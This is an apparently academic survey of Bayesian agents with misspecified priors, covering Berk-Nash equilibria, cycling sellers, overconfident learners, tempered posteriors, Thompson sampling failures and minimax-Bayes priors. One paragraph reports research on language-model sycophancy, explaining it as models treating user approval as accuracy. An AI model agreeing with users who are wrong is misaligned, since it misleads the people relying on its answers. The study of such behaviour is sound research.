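An agent whose prior gives the true environment no weight can still become certain of something, but what it becomes certain of is false. Berk proved the basic result in 1966 for an agent that only watches data and does not influence them. As Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) summarise it in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If $q(y)$ is the true probability of observation $y$ and $q_\theta(y)$ its probability under model $\theta$, this divergence is

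$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\theta) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_\theta(y)}.$$

It is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other.

Suppose 10% of visitors click on an ad, but the agent considers only two click rates, 1% and 25%. The divergence is 0.144 for the first model and 0.072 for the second. The 25% model fits better, even though 1% is closer to 10%, because each click is strong evidence against a model that gives clicks a very low probability. After 100 visitors and ten clicks, an agent that started with equal weights gives the 25% model a probability of 99.9%, and more data will make it more certain.

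If two models fit equally well, the posterior may never converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 1/4 and 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favor of the 3/4 model and each tail divides them by three, so the agent swings forever between near certainty in one model and in the other.

### When the agent's actions determine the data

Berk's theorem takes the source of the data as given, but an agent that acts changes the source whenever it changes its behaviour. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of rounds in which it takes action $a$. The fit of a model is then a weighted average over actions:

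$$K(\theta,\sigma) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

An action that the agent never takes has no weight, so a model can be completely wrong about it and still fit perfectly.

The agent's belief determines its policy, and its policy determines which model fits best, so one has to solve for both together. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a solution as a policy $\sigma$ for which some belief meets two conditions:

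- Every action that $\sigma$ uses has the highest expected reward under the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to models that minimise $K(\theta,\sigma)$.

In a Nash equilibrium, the second condition would require correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many actions and outcomes, although the agent may have to mix several actions. The definition also covers agents whose prior has the truth in its support but who are wrong only about actions they have stopped trying, as in incomplete learning.

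A prior that rules out the true environment can still lead to good actions. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays a progressive tax but believes that the tax is a fixed share of income. The worker mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on additional income, which is higher, and works too much. If the worker instead fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, the estimated slope converges to the true average marginal rate, given normally distributed income shocks. The worker then chooses the best level of effort, even though this model is also false.

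### Nyarko's cycle

Sometimes no single action is an equilibrium. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives the example of a seller who can charge a high or a low price and has a wrong model of demand. At the low price, customers seem to care little about price, so the seller raises it. At the high price, they seem to care a lot, so the seller lowers it again.

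Nyarko's seller considers a continuum of demand curves, but Fudenberg and colleagues get the same cycle with only two models, here called H and L. The table shows average profits relative to a baseline.

| Price | Prediction of model H | Prediction of model L | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

Suppose the seller starts out favouring H and charges the high price. The average profit of −1.3 is 2.3 below H's prediction and 1.7 above L's. When profits have normal noise with variance $s^2$, a model's divergence is its squared error divided by $2s^2$, so L has the smaller divergence and gains weight. Once L is more likely, the seller switches to the low price and again earns −1.3 on average. This is 2.3 below L's prediction and 1.7 above H's, so H gains weight until the seller switches back. The cycle never ends, because each price produces evidence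 against the model under which it is the better choice.

A mixture can still be an equilibrium. If the seller charges each price half the time, the two models fit equally well, and a seller who considers them equally likely has no preference between the prices.

Esponda and Pouzo work out a less symmetric case, in which a seller can charge either 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and two units at a price of 10. The seller assumes that average sales equal $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5, but the true values are $a=42$ and $b=4$. If the seller always charges 2, it earns 68 on average, and the best-fitting model, $a=40$ and $b=3$, predicts 100 at a price of 10. If the seller always charges 10, it earns 20, and the best-fitting models predict between 54 and 60 at a price of 2. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in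 35 out of 36 rounds and believes that $a=40$ and $b=10/3$, which makes the two prices look equally profitable. Its average revenue is about 66.7, or 2% less than if it always charged 2.

The sellers in these examples don't have to randomise. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the share of rounds spent on each action can converge even when the learner keeps switching actions. After $t$ rounds, one more choice changes these shares by at most about $1/t$, so they change more and more smoothly. They drift towards whichever action is best under the model that fits the current shares. In the example with prices of 2 and 10, a seller that has charged 2 too often starts to prefer 10, and vice versa, which pushes the shares towards 35/36 and 1/36.

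When an agent has three actions, even the share of time it spends on each may never settle. Esponda and colleagues construct an agent that wrongly believes its actions have no effect on what it observes. Repeating the first action makes it prefer the second, repeating the second makes it prefer the third, and repeating the third makes it prefer the first. Because the agent's belief depends on its whole history, it must repeat each action for longer and longer before it switches.

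### Patience can make things worse

Fudenberg and colleagues also let the two-model seller charge a middle price. Both models predict a profit of 0 at this price, so sales there don't favor either model. The true average profit there is −0.3, 1 more than the seller earns at the other prices.

A seller who thinks only about current profit prefers the middle price whenever its probability for H is between 1/4 and 3/4. Its belief eventually enters this range, and it then charges the middle price forever. A very patient seller never charges that price. Even when it considers the two models equally likely, it expects to gain a lot from finding out which is right, so it keeps experimenting with the high and low prices. The evidence keeps shifting from one model to the other because neither is right.

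The threshold is a discount rate of $6/s^2$. If the noise has a standard deviation of $s = 10$, this is 0.06 per unit of time, or a discount factor of about 0.94. Sellers more patient than this earn 1 less per unit of time, forever, than less patient ones. In Fudenberg and He's theorem, patience instead protects the agent, but the theorem requires a prior that does not exclude whole regions of possible environments.

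In any problem with two models and normal noise, the agent may settle on the action that is best under one model if the data from that action favour that model, but not if they favour the other. If each model's best action produces data that favour the other model, the agent can settle only on an uninformative action, which a sufficiently patient agent will avoid. If one model is closer to the truth for every action, beliefs converge however patient the agent is.

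### When learning leads away from the best action

The agent in Nyarko's cycle keeps changing its mind. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) instead describes agents that start with the best action and steadily learn to take worse ones. One example is a manager who overestimates their own ability and blames the team for disappointing results. The manager tightens control, which makes results worse, and then thinks even less of the team.

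In a simple version, average output is

$$a + \varphi - L(e-\varphi),$$

where $a$ is the agent's ability, $\varphi$ is an unknown outside condition, $e$ is the agent's action, and $L$ is the loss when the action does not match the condition. Suppose $a$ and $\varphi$ are both 0 and each unit of mismatch costs about 0.8. The agent is certain that its ability is 1, so its prior excludes the truth.

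The agent starts with the best action, $e=0$, and produces 0 on average. It expected 1, so it concludes that conditions are worse than it thought. If it could not change its action, its estimate of $\varphi$ would stop at −0.56 and its output would stay at 0. But it adjusts its action to −0.56, and output falls to −0.44. This lowers its estimate to −1.05, and it adjusts again. The process ends at an estimate of −5, where the output the agent expects, $1-5=-4$, matches the output it gets.

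A larger penalty for mismatch makes the outcome worse. With a penalty of 0.9 per unit of mismatch, the estimate falls to −10 and the agent loses 9 per round. With a penalty of 0.5, the estimate falls only to −2 and the agent loses 1. Underconfidence does much less harm, because the agent's mistakes push its estimate back towards the truth. An agent that believes its ability is −1 settles on an estimate of 0.56 and, with a penalty of 0.8, loses only 0.44. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this version of the model the loss from underconfidence can never exceed the error about ability, whereas the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of it.

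The agent's errors can also cancel out. If output depends only on the agent's effort and the team's total ability, $a+\varphi$, an agent that overestimates its own ability will underestimate its teammates' ability by the same amount. It still estimates the total correctly, so it chooses the best level of effort.

The theory has some experimental support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased participants experiment and gather new information did not correct their beliefs, and in some cases made those beliefs worse.

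### Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the agent's policy also affects which states it visits, and therefore which transitions its model has to fit. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2015) extend their definition to MDPs by weighting each model's errors by how often the agent takes each action in each state in the long run. In equilibrium, the policy must be optimal in an MDP whose transition probabilities are averaged over the agent's belief. That belief no longer changes, so the agent can solve an ordinary MDP instead of a Bayes-adaptive one.

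One of their examples is a worker who doesn't realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are hard to find. The worker mostly searches for jobs in bad times, becomes too pessimistic about future offers, and accepts wages that are too low.

Holding the belief fixed while planning is harmless if the agent is impatient enough, but it can mislead a patient agent. Suppose an agent has two attempts to open a door and believes it equally likely that the door always opens or never does. If it plans with this belief fixed, it treats the attempts as two independent coin flips and expects to succeed 75% of the time. If it allows for learning, it expects to succeed only 50% of the time, because a failed first attempt would show that the door never opens. Anticipating new information can therefore lower the value of a plan, which cannot happen in a bandit. To rule out this problem for patient agents,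 Esponda and Pouzo consider only steady states in which the agent believes it has nothing left to learn.

### When does behaviour settle?

The strongest convergence results are for problems in which a single number summarises what the agent is learning. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs converge with probability one if the models differ in one parameter, each mixture of actions has a unique best-fitting model, and there are finitely many equilibrium models. The agent may still alternate between actions that look equally good. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the overconfident agent's beliefs and actions both converge if it maximises current output. The agent eventually rules out very high and very low values of $\varphi$. This limits its actions, which limits the values it can still believe, until only one is left. The result also holds for patient agents if output is linear in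 $\varphi$ and some further conditions are met. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) establish convergence for a wider class of problems with continuous states and actions, again when one number summarises the agent's beliefs.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, an agent can settle on an action only if it is optimal under every belief over the models that best fit the data that action generates. Being optimal under one of these beliefs is not enough, because the agent's belief may keep moving between models that fit equally well, as with the fair coin, until a different action becomes optimal.

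If an action is strictly best under all the best-fitting models, then for some starting beliefs the agent will almost certainly settle on it, whatever its discount factor. The agent has a positive chance of settling on the action from any starting weights on the models if it believes that its actions don't affect outcomes, or if it treats the arms of a bandit as independent and is patient enough.

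A result that Esponda and Pouzo published in 2025 also covers agents that never settle. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Epistemic Traps* as a process of elimination. The process starts with all actions and removes any that would not be optimal under any belief the agent could form from data on the remaining actions. This repeats until no more can be removed. If the agent eventually chooses what is best under its current beliefs, it can keep returning only to the actions that survive.

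This may not rule out much. For the seller with three prices, it rules out none of them. Data from the high price favour the low price and vice versa. At the middle price, the models fit equally well, so any belief is possible.

Xu and colleagues apply the theory to language models. They explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as optimal behaviour for an agent whose model of the world wrongly equates approval with accuracy. In their experiments, six model families behaved as predicted. This is only weak evidence that language models form beliefs as the theory assumes, because similar behaviour can arise without a consistent posterior, as it did in the transformers that Chen and colleagues tested.

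### Why the agent may not notice

Bayes' rule rescales the models' weights to sum to one, so the posterior shows how well each model fits relative to the others, but not whether they all fit badly. In the ad example, the agent is 99.9% sure of the 25% model after ten clicks from 100 visitors. The chance of ten or fewer clicks is about one in 7,000 under that model, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million under the 1% model. Checking each model against the data would cast doubt on both, but updating the posterior does not include such a check. Tempering the posterior would make the agent less certain, but it would not add the missing model.

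Whether a check reveals a wrong model depends on what it compares. In the equilibrium with prices of 2 and 10, the seller predicts its average revenue exactly, so a check of total revenue would not reveal the error. But at a price of 10, the seller expects to sell 6.7 units and sells only 2 on average. If the noise in sales has a standard deviation of 1, as the seller assumes, even one round at that price is strong evidence against the model.

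Fudenberg and colleagues consider the objection that a seller caught in an endless cycle would become suspicious. They reply that with normally distributed noise, any sequence of profits is possible under the seller's models, so a Bayesian seller need not reject the models. One can also read their results as describing what happens before the seller runs a separate test and abandons its models.

The overconfident agent might pass such a test. Heidhues and colleagues suppose that it looks back over unlimited data, subtracts the output it now predicts for each round, and compares what remains with the known noise distribution. The two match, because the agent has settled on an action for which its prediction is correct. It would discover the error if it had to keep trying different actions. With a mismatch cost of 0.8, its final model predicts an output of −8 for the original action, $e=0$,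 which in fact produces 0. But the agent has no reason to try that action again, because the agent is almost certain that doing so would lower output by 4 units and teach it nothing.

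## Does trusting the data less protect the agent?

An agent that takes its model at face value can become nearly certain of something false, as when ten clicks from 100 visitors convinced it that an ad's click rate was 25%. One precaution is to make each observation count for less. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)^{\alpha}\,p(\theta).$$

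At $\alpha = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\alpha = 0$ the agent never learns. In the ad example, $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the agent's confidence in the 25% model from 99.9% to 67%. But this only delays the error, because the agent is 99.9% sure again after 1,000 visitors with the same share of clicks.

Tempering can help if the likelihood is wrong, but it gives a bad prior more weight. With a beta prior, each success or failure adds $\alpha$ to the counts instead of 1. Suppose an arm's prior is Beta(1,9), with a mean of 0.1, and the agent records 30 successes in 40 trials. The ordinary posterior is Beta(31,19), with a mean of 0.62. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is Beta(4,10), with a mean of 0.29. If the trials were independent, the prior was far too pessimistic, but tempering keeps the estimate close to it. When the alternative is a safe arm with a reward of 0.5, Thompson sampling picks the uncertain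 arm 96% of the time with the ordinary posterior and 5% with the tempered one.

Now suppose the prior is reasonable but a logging error recorded every result ten times. The 40 trials then represent only four visitors, three of whom clicked, so the correct posterior is Beta(1+3, 9+1), the same as the tempered one. The agent can't tell from the counts alone which situation it is in.

Tempering also doesn't change the agent's beliefs about an arm it has never tried. Without data there is no likelihood to temper, so a sceptical Beta(1,20) prior stays the same at every $\alpha$.

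### Regression with the wrong noise model

The best-known case for tempering comes from ordinary statistics. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a regression problem with up to 50 input variables. Half the data points were uninformative, with every input and the outcome exactly zero. In the other half, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus normal noise. The Bayesian models wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but one of them used only the four relevant inputs and predicted the correct average outcome for every point.

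The posterior favoured models with many irrelevant inputs when it should have settled on that model, and its predictions were poor. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even more data when there were 100 possible inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not a proof, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. When the noise was constant, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well with either number of possible inputs.

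The trouble comes from averaging over models. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma^2\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients, the variance of the prediction at input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2\,(1 + x\,\Sigma\,x^{\top}).$$

Uncertain coefficients make predictions much wider at large inputs but hardly affect them where all inputs are zero. An average over complicated models can therefore imitate noise that varies from point to point, which no single model in the set can do. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the better fit, even though the coefficients that produce it are wrong.

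SafeBayes, the remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen test, chooses $\alpha$ from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, and scores its prediction of the next. It then picks the $\alpha$ with the lowest total of

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\alpha(\cdot \mid \text{earlier data})}\big[-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big].$$

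SafeBayes scores each $\alpha$ by the expected loss from predicting with one model drawn at random from the posterior. The usual Bayesian score averages the models' predictions first and then takes the logarithm. Suppose two equally weighted models give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but a randomly drawn model has an expected loss of 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior spread over models that disagree, and that spread is what allowed the average to imitate the varying noise. The usual score tends to choose an $\alpha$ close to 1, which does not fix the problem.

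In a simpler version with 100 data points, SafeBayes set $\alpha$ to about 0.4. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points to predict as well with the wrong noise model as with the right one. That is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. With the right model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

But the prior in these experiments was good. It centred every coefficient on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 at the true average noise level, and the true coefficients were all 0 or 0.1, so giving the prior more weight moved the estimates toward the true values. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. An earlier convergence proof for SafeBayes assumes independent draws from one fixed source, and a bandit agent's data don't meet that assumption.

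### How linear Thompson sampling can stop exploring

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, and its expected reward is $a^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ unknown coefficients. Linear Thompson sampling uses a Gaussian prior for $\theta$. If the prior and the assumed noise are correct, its Bayesian regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed environment, researchers had proved only a weaker bound, of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, and only for a version that samples from the posterior with its variance multiplied by about $d$.

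Hamidi and Bayati (2020) show in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that, without this inflation, a slightly wrong prior or noise model can make regret grow in proportion to $T$ for a time exponential in $d$.

One of their constructions uses three fixed actions. Take 1,200 coefficients. The agent believes that they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but they are actually centred on 1. The actions are:

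- doing nothing, which has an expected reward of 0
- a bad action, whose expected reward is minus the sum of the first 400 coefficients, divided by 20, or about −20
- a good action, which adds the other 800 coefficients to the same negative sum before dividing by 20, for about +20.

All three actions have an expected reward of 0 under the agent's prior, and the agent starts with the bad action a quarter of the time. Suppose it does so and receives −20. It assumes a noise variance of 1, so its estimate for the bad action falls halfway, to −10. The good action's reward includes the same negative sum, so its estimate also falls to −10, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The probability that the next draw favours the good action over doing nothing is now about one in 8 billion. The agent learns nothing about the coefficients while it does nothing, so it waits about 8 billion rounds on average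 and loses about 20 in each. The agent is right that the first 400 coefficients hurt the good action, but its prior gives it no reason to think that the other 800 help.

The other construction shows that data that are less noisy than the agent expects can also mislead it. The coefficients come in pairs. The agent observes each coefficient once, then chooses one from each pair to observe again. The observations contain no noise, but the agent assumes a noise variance of 1, so its estimate moves halfway to the true value after one observation and two thirds of the way after two. It tends to choose the larger coefficient for the second observation, which raises its estimates by an average of 0.054 per pair. This small excess accumulates over many pairs. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and an action's reward is minus the sum of all 20,000 coefficients, divided by 100. The agent's estimate for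 this action averages −5.4, with a posterior standard deviation of only 0.9, although the action is as likely to be good as bad. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the agent can ignore a good action for a very long time. In Hamidi and Bayati's simulations of this noiseless case, the expected number of failures grew rapidly with the number of coefficients, as their theory predicts.

The same analysis explains the factor of $d$. A random draw in $d$ dimensions has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given direction. If the agent's error points along the best action, the draws must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long to compensate, so their variance must be $d$ times as large. With a correct prior and noise model, the error points in a random direction, and the draws don't need to be inflated.

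### Tempering as variance inflation

Tempering produces this inflation without a separate step. With a standard normal prior and noise variance 1, the inverse of the tempered posterior's covariance matrix is $I + \alpha\sum_s a_s a_s^\top$. If the agent has tried one coefficient $n$ times by itself, that coefficient's variance is $1/(1+\alpha n)$. The table uses $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 1/d$.

| Observations | Ordinary variance | Tempered variance | Inflation |
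|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 10 times |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 50 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 times |

Once the data outweigh the prior, the variance is about $d$ times as large as usual. In the example with 1,200 coefficients, the single bad reward lowers the agent's estimate for the good action only to about −0.02 when $\alpha = 1/1{,}200$, and the agent still picks that action about 40% of the time.

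*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) proves that with $\alpha = 1/d$, expected regret in a fixed environment is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\log T$. For any $\alpha$ that does not shrink with $d$, the paper's bound grows exponentially in $d$. The paper also constructs problems in which the tempered agent's regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, so a better proof could not remove the extra $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 coefficients, ignoring constants and logarithms, $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than $T$ only after a million rounds.

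Jaiswal and colleagues' theorem places mild conditions on the prior. The prior must put enough probability near the truth, its density must be continuous, bounded and positive on every bounded region, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian. A badly centred Gaussian prior meets these conditions, but the constant in the bound grows as the prior density near the truth falls relative to its peak. If the truth is five standard deviations from the centre, this ratio is at most about 4 in a million, which multiplies the main part of the bound by at least 500. The theorem also assumes that the model of the rewards is right, so it does not cover the wrong likelihoods for which Grünwald and van Ommen recommend tempering. Jaiswal and colleagues leave misspecified models for future work.

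Jaiswal and colleagues describe tempering as the same algorithm as variance inflation, but the two are exactly equivalent only if the agents start from different priors. For a Gaussian prior, tempering with $\alpha = 1/d$ is equivalent to making the prior count for $d$ times as many observations, updating as usual, and then multiplying the posterior variance by $d$. The difference matters when the prior is wrong. Suppose $d = 100$, the prior mean for a coefficient is −1, the prior counts for one observation, and 100 observations average 1. Variance inflation gives an estimate of 0.98, while tempering gives 0. If the main concern is a wrong prior, inflating the variance is the safer choice.

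Full inflation can also be excessive. Hamidi and Bayati prove that much less is enough if the best action points in varied directions over time and the agent is about equally uncertain in all directions. In their test, with 50 coefficients and 100 random actions per round, the agent used a small fixed inflation while its uncertainty was evenly spread and full inflation otherwise. Its regret was much closer to ordinary Thompson sampling's than to the fully inflated version's.

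### Favouring models that promise more

Neither tempering nor inflation helps if the agent's usual action provides no information about which model is true. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and $N$ equally likely models. All models predict 0.5 for the first action. The true model predicts 1 for the second action, and the others predict at most 0.4. Thompson sampling tries the second action only when it draws the true model, which happens with probability $1/N$ in each round. Until then, every observation is equally likely under all the models, so the posterior doesn't change, even if the likelihood is raised to a power. With a million models and a million rounds, the expected regret is at least 184,000.

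Zhang's correction, Feel-Good Thompson sampling, gives models extra weight if they predict high rewards. The agent samples $\theta$ with probability proportional to

$$p(\theta)\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_s \big(f_\theta(a_s)-r_s\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_s \min\big(b,\ \max_a f_\theta(a)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_\theta(a)$ is the reward that model $\theta$ predicts for action $a$, $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$, and $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants. The first sum measures how badly the model fits the data. The second is a bonus for the best reward the model promises, up to a limit of $b$. In the example, the true model promises 1 and the others 0.5, so with $b=1$ its odds against each of them grow by a factor of $e^{\lambda/2}$ per round. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the agent has an even chance of trying the second action within about 12,000 rounds, compared with about 690,000 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

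The same bonus helps an agent that has a safe arm giving 0.5 and an untried arm with a sceptical Beta(1,20) prior. Ordinary Thompson sampling takes about 730,000 rounds to reach an even chance of having tried the second arm, with or without tempering. With the bonus at $\lambda = 0.001$, it takes about 62,000. That is still slow, but the bonus directly counteracts the prior's pessimism, which tempering leaves unchanged.

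For $K$ actions and $N$ equally likely models, one of which is true, Zhang proves that regret is at most $4\sqrt{(K+2)T\ln N}$ with a suitable $\lambda$. The true model's prior probability is $p = 1/N$, so a smaller $p$ raises this bound only through a logarithm. In Liu and Li's worst case for Thompson sampling, regret grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$. In linear bandits, Zhang's bound is of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$, without the extra $\sqrt{d}$. If no model is exactly right, the bound includes an added loss per round proportional to the best model's error.

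The agent usually has to approximate this modified posterior, and the approximation can undo the benefit. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) compared the method with ordinary Thompson sampling on eleven benchmarks. The method generally did better in linear and logistic bandits, where the posterior samples were accurate, but tended to do worse when a neural network predicted the rewards. Larger bonuses helped when the samples were accurate but hurt when they were noisy. In several of the neural tests, the method's performance collapsed quickly while ordinary Thompson sampling remained competitive.

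### Sharper posteriors in deep Q-learning

With neural networks, researchers have also found that more confident posteriors can work better than correct Bayesian updating. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, studied deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future return from each action. Their agent has a prior over the network's weights and a likelihood for its prediction errors from one step to the next, and it explores by Thompson sampling. They changed the posterior to

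$$\big(p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/\tau},$$

where a temperature $\tau$ below 1 makes it sharper. The power applies to the prior as well as the likelihood, so unlike tempering, it changes the agent's confidence without changing the balance between prior and data.

They compared temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four simplified Atari games, with 50 random seeds. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game for which they had tuned the agent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the agent trains ten networks, each towards the most probable weights, instead of sampling from the posterior. This version also did better in tests with 40 seeds on Deep Sea, the grid that requires a long series of exploratory moves.

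Van der Vaart and colleagues suspected that the prior was partly to blame. They trained ordinary Q-learning agents in 18 environments and found that the weights included more extreme values than would be likely under the usual Gaussian prior. A Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, fitted the weights better. Switching to it improved the scores at a temperature of 1 without retuning. A prior learned from the weights of networks trained on other environments improved them further and nearly closed the gap in scores between temperatures 1 and 0 in three of the four games. Better priors made little difference at a temperature of 0. These results, from 30 seeds, suggest that sharpening the posterior had been compensating for a bad prior, and that replacing the prior removed much of the need to sharpen the posterior.

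The likelihood was wrong too. In each of 19 environments, statistical tests rejected both the normal and the logistic distribution for the prediction errors. Van der Vaart and colleagues then gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the errors of an already trained agent in the same game. With this likelihood, the agent scored higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0 in three games, but all scores were much lower than with the learned prior alone, and in the fourth game the agent learned nothing. The likelihood also serves as the network's training loss, and the fitted one's sharp peak probably makes training unstable, especially early on, when errors are still large.

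## Can the prior be chosen to limit the worst case?

Tempering changes how an agent updates its prior. A designer can instead choose a prior that limits how badly the agent can do in any environment it might face. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky arm, a less confident prior would have made the risky arm worth testing.

The minimax-Bayes approach treats the search for such a prior as a game. The agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks a prior, neither knowing the other's choice. Nature tries to maximise the agent's Bayesian regret under that prior, and the agent tries to minimise it. Nature's best choice is called the least favourable prior, and the agent's is called the minimax-Bayes policy.

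### A one-step example

Suppose the agent acts only once. In environment 1, the first arm gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. In environment 2, the first arm gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. If the agent picks the first arm with probability $x$, its regret is $1-x$ in environment 1 and $x/2$ in environment 2. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at $x = 2/3$ and gives a regret of 1/3 in both environments.

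Let $w$ be the prior probability that nature gives to environment 1. The first arm has an expected regret of $(1-w)/2$ and the second an expected regret of $w$. The agent would take the arm with the lower regret, so nature does best by making them equal, at $w = 1/3$. The expected regret is then 1/3 whatever the agent does. Since the agent can also keep its regret down to 1/3, neither can improve on these choices.

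A Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior would always take the first arm and have a regret of 0.5 in environment 2. The minimax policy reduces this worst-case regret to 0.33, but raises the average regret from 0.25 to 0.33 if the two environments are equally common.

An agent given the least favourable prior is protected against the worst case only if it also mixes the arms in the right proportion. Under that prior, $w = 1/3$, both arms look equally good, so always taking the first is Bayes-optimal, yet it loses 0.5 in environment 2. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about MDPs, where the minimax policy may have to mix several policies that are all optimal for the least favourable prior.

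They also explain why the payoff should be regret and not reward. If a third environment is added in which both arms give zero reward, a nature that minimises reward puts all its weight there, and every policy becomes equally good. Regret in that environment is always zero, so a nature that maximises regret puts no weight on it. Even without the third environment, an agent that maximises its lowest expected reward would take the first arm only a third of the time. That guarantees an expected reward of 1/3, but leaves a regret of 2/3 in environment 1.

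### When the game has a solution

The argument above depends on the game having a value, meaning that the order of moves makes no difference. This fails if the agent can't randomise. The lowest regret the agent could guarantee by moving first would then be 0.5, while nature could force a regret of only 1/3 by moving first.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game has a value if there are finitely many MDPs, states and actions, the horizon is finite, and the agent knows the reward function. Any randomised policy is then equivalent to a random choice among finitely many deterministic ones, so the regret is linear in each player's probabilities and the standard minimax theorem applies. To solve the minimax problem, the agent must generally be able to both randomise and use the whole history. Simpler policies are enough in two related problems: a known MDP has an optimal deterministic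 policy that depends only on the current state, and a fixed prior has an optimal deterministic policy that depends on the history.

*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions. The extension requires regret to be bounded and to vary continuously with the environment's parameters, which must form a compact set (for example, all success rates from 0 to 1). The theorem turns bounds on average regret into bounds for single environments. Bubeck and Liu's limit of $14\sqrt{KT}$ on Bayesian regret holds for every prior, so for arms that succeed or fail, some policy must have a regret of at most $14\sqrt{KT}$ in every environment, though the argument does not identify that policy.

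The extended theorem lets nature use any prior over the set. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value if nature may use only one family of priors, such as Dirichlet distributions. The usual proof does not cover that case, because a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions is generally not a Dirichlet distribution.

### Computing the least favourable prior

A 2014 precursor, *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis), uses an algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy on a finite list. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst prior for the current mixture of policies and gives more weight to the policies that do well against it. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but each round requires an estimate of every policy's value. A bandit with two arms that succeed or fail already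 has about two billion deterministic policies over five pulls. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis concluded that there did not appear to be a useful procedure for larger problems.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use two methods. The first, for a finite set of MDPs, repeatedly discards priors that cannot be least favourable. In the one-step example, it might start at $w = 0.5$, where the first arm is Bayes-optimal and has regret $(1-w)/2$. At any higher $w$, this arm's regret is lower, and the best policy's regret is no higher than this arm's, so the method discards everything above 0.5. At $w = 0.25$ the second arm is best, and the same reasoning removes everything below 0.25. Testing 0.375 next removes everything above that, and further cuts narrow the interval around 1/3. With more environments, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. But each cut requires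 the Bayes-optimal policy for some prior, which is feasible to compute only for short horizons.

The second method, gradient descent-ascent, adjusts a policy to lower regret and a prior to raise it, changing both together in small steps. It provably reaches an approximately stationary point when there are finitely many MDPs and the policy has separate parameters for every history. The bound on the number of steps grows at least as the tenth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by at least 1,000. There is no guarantee for Dirichlet priors or neural networks.

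### What least favourable priors look like

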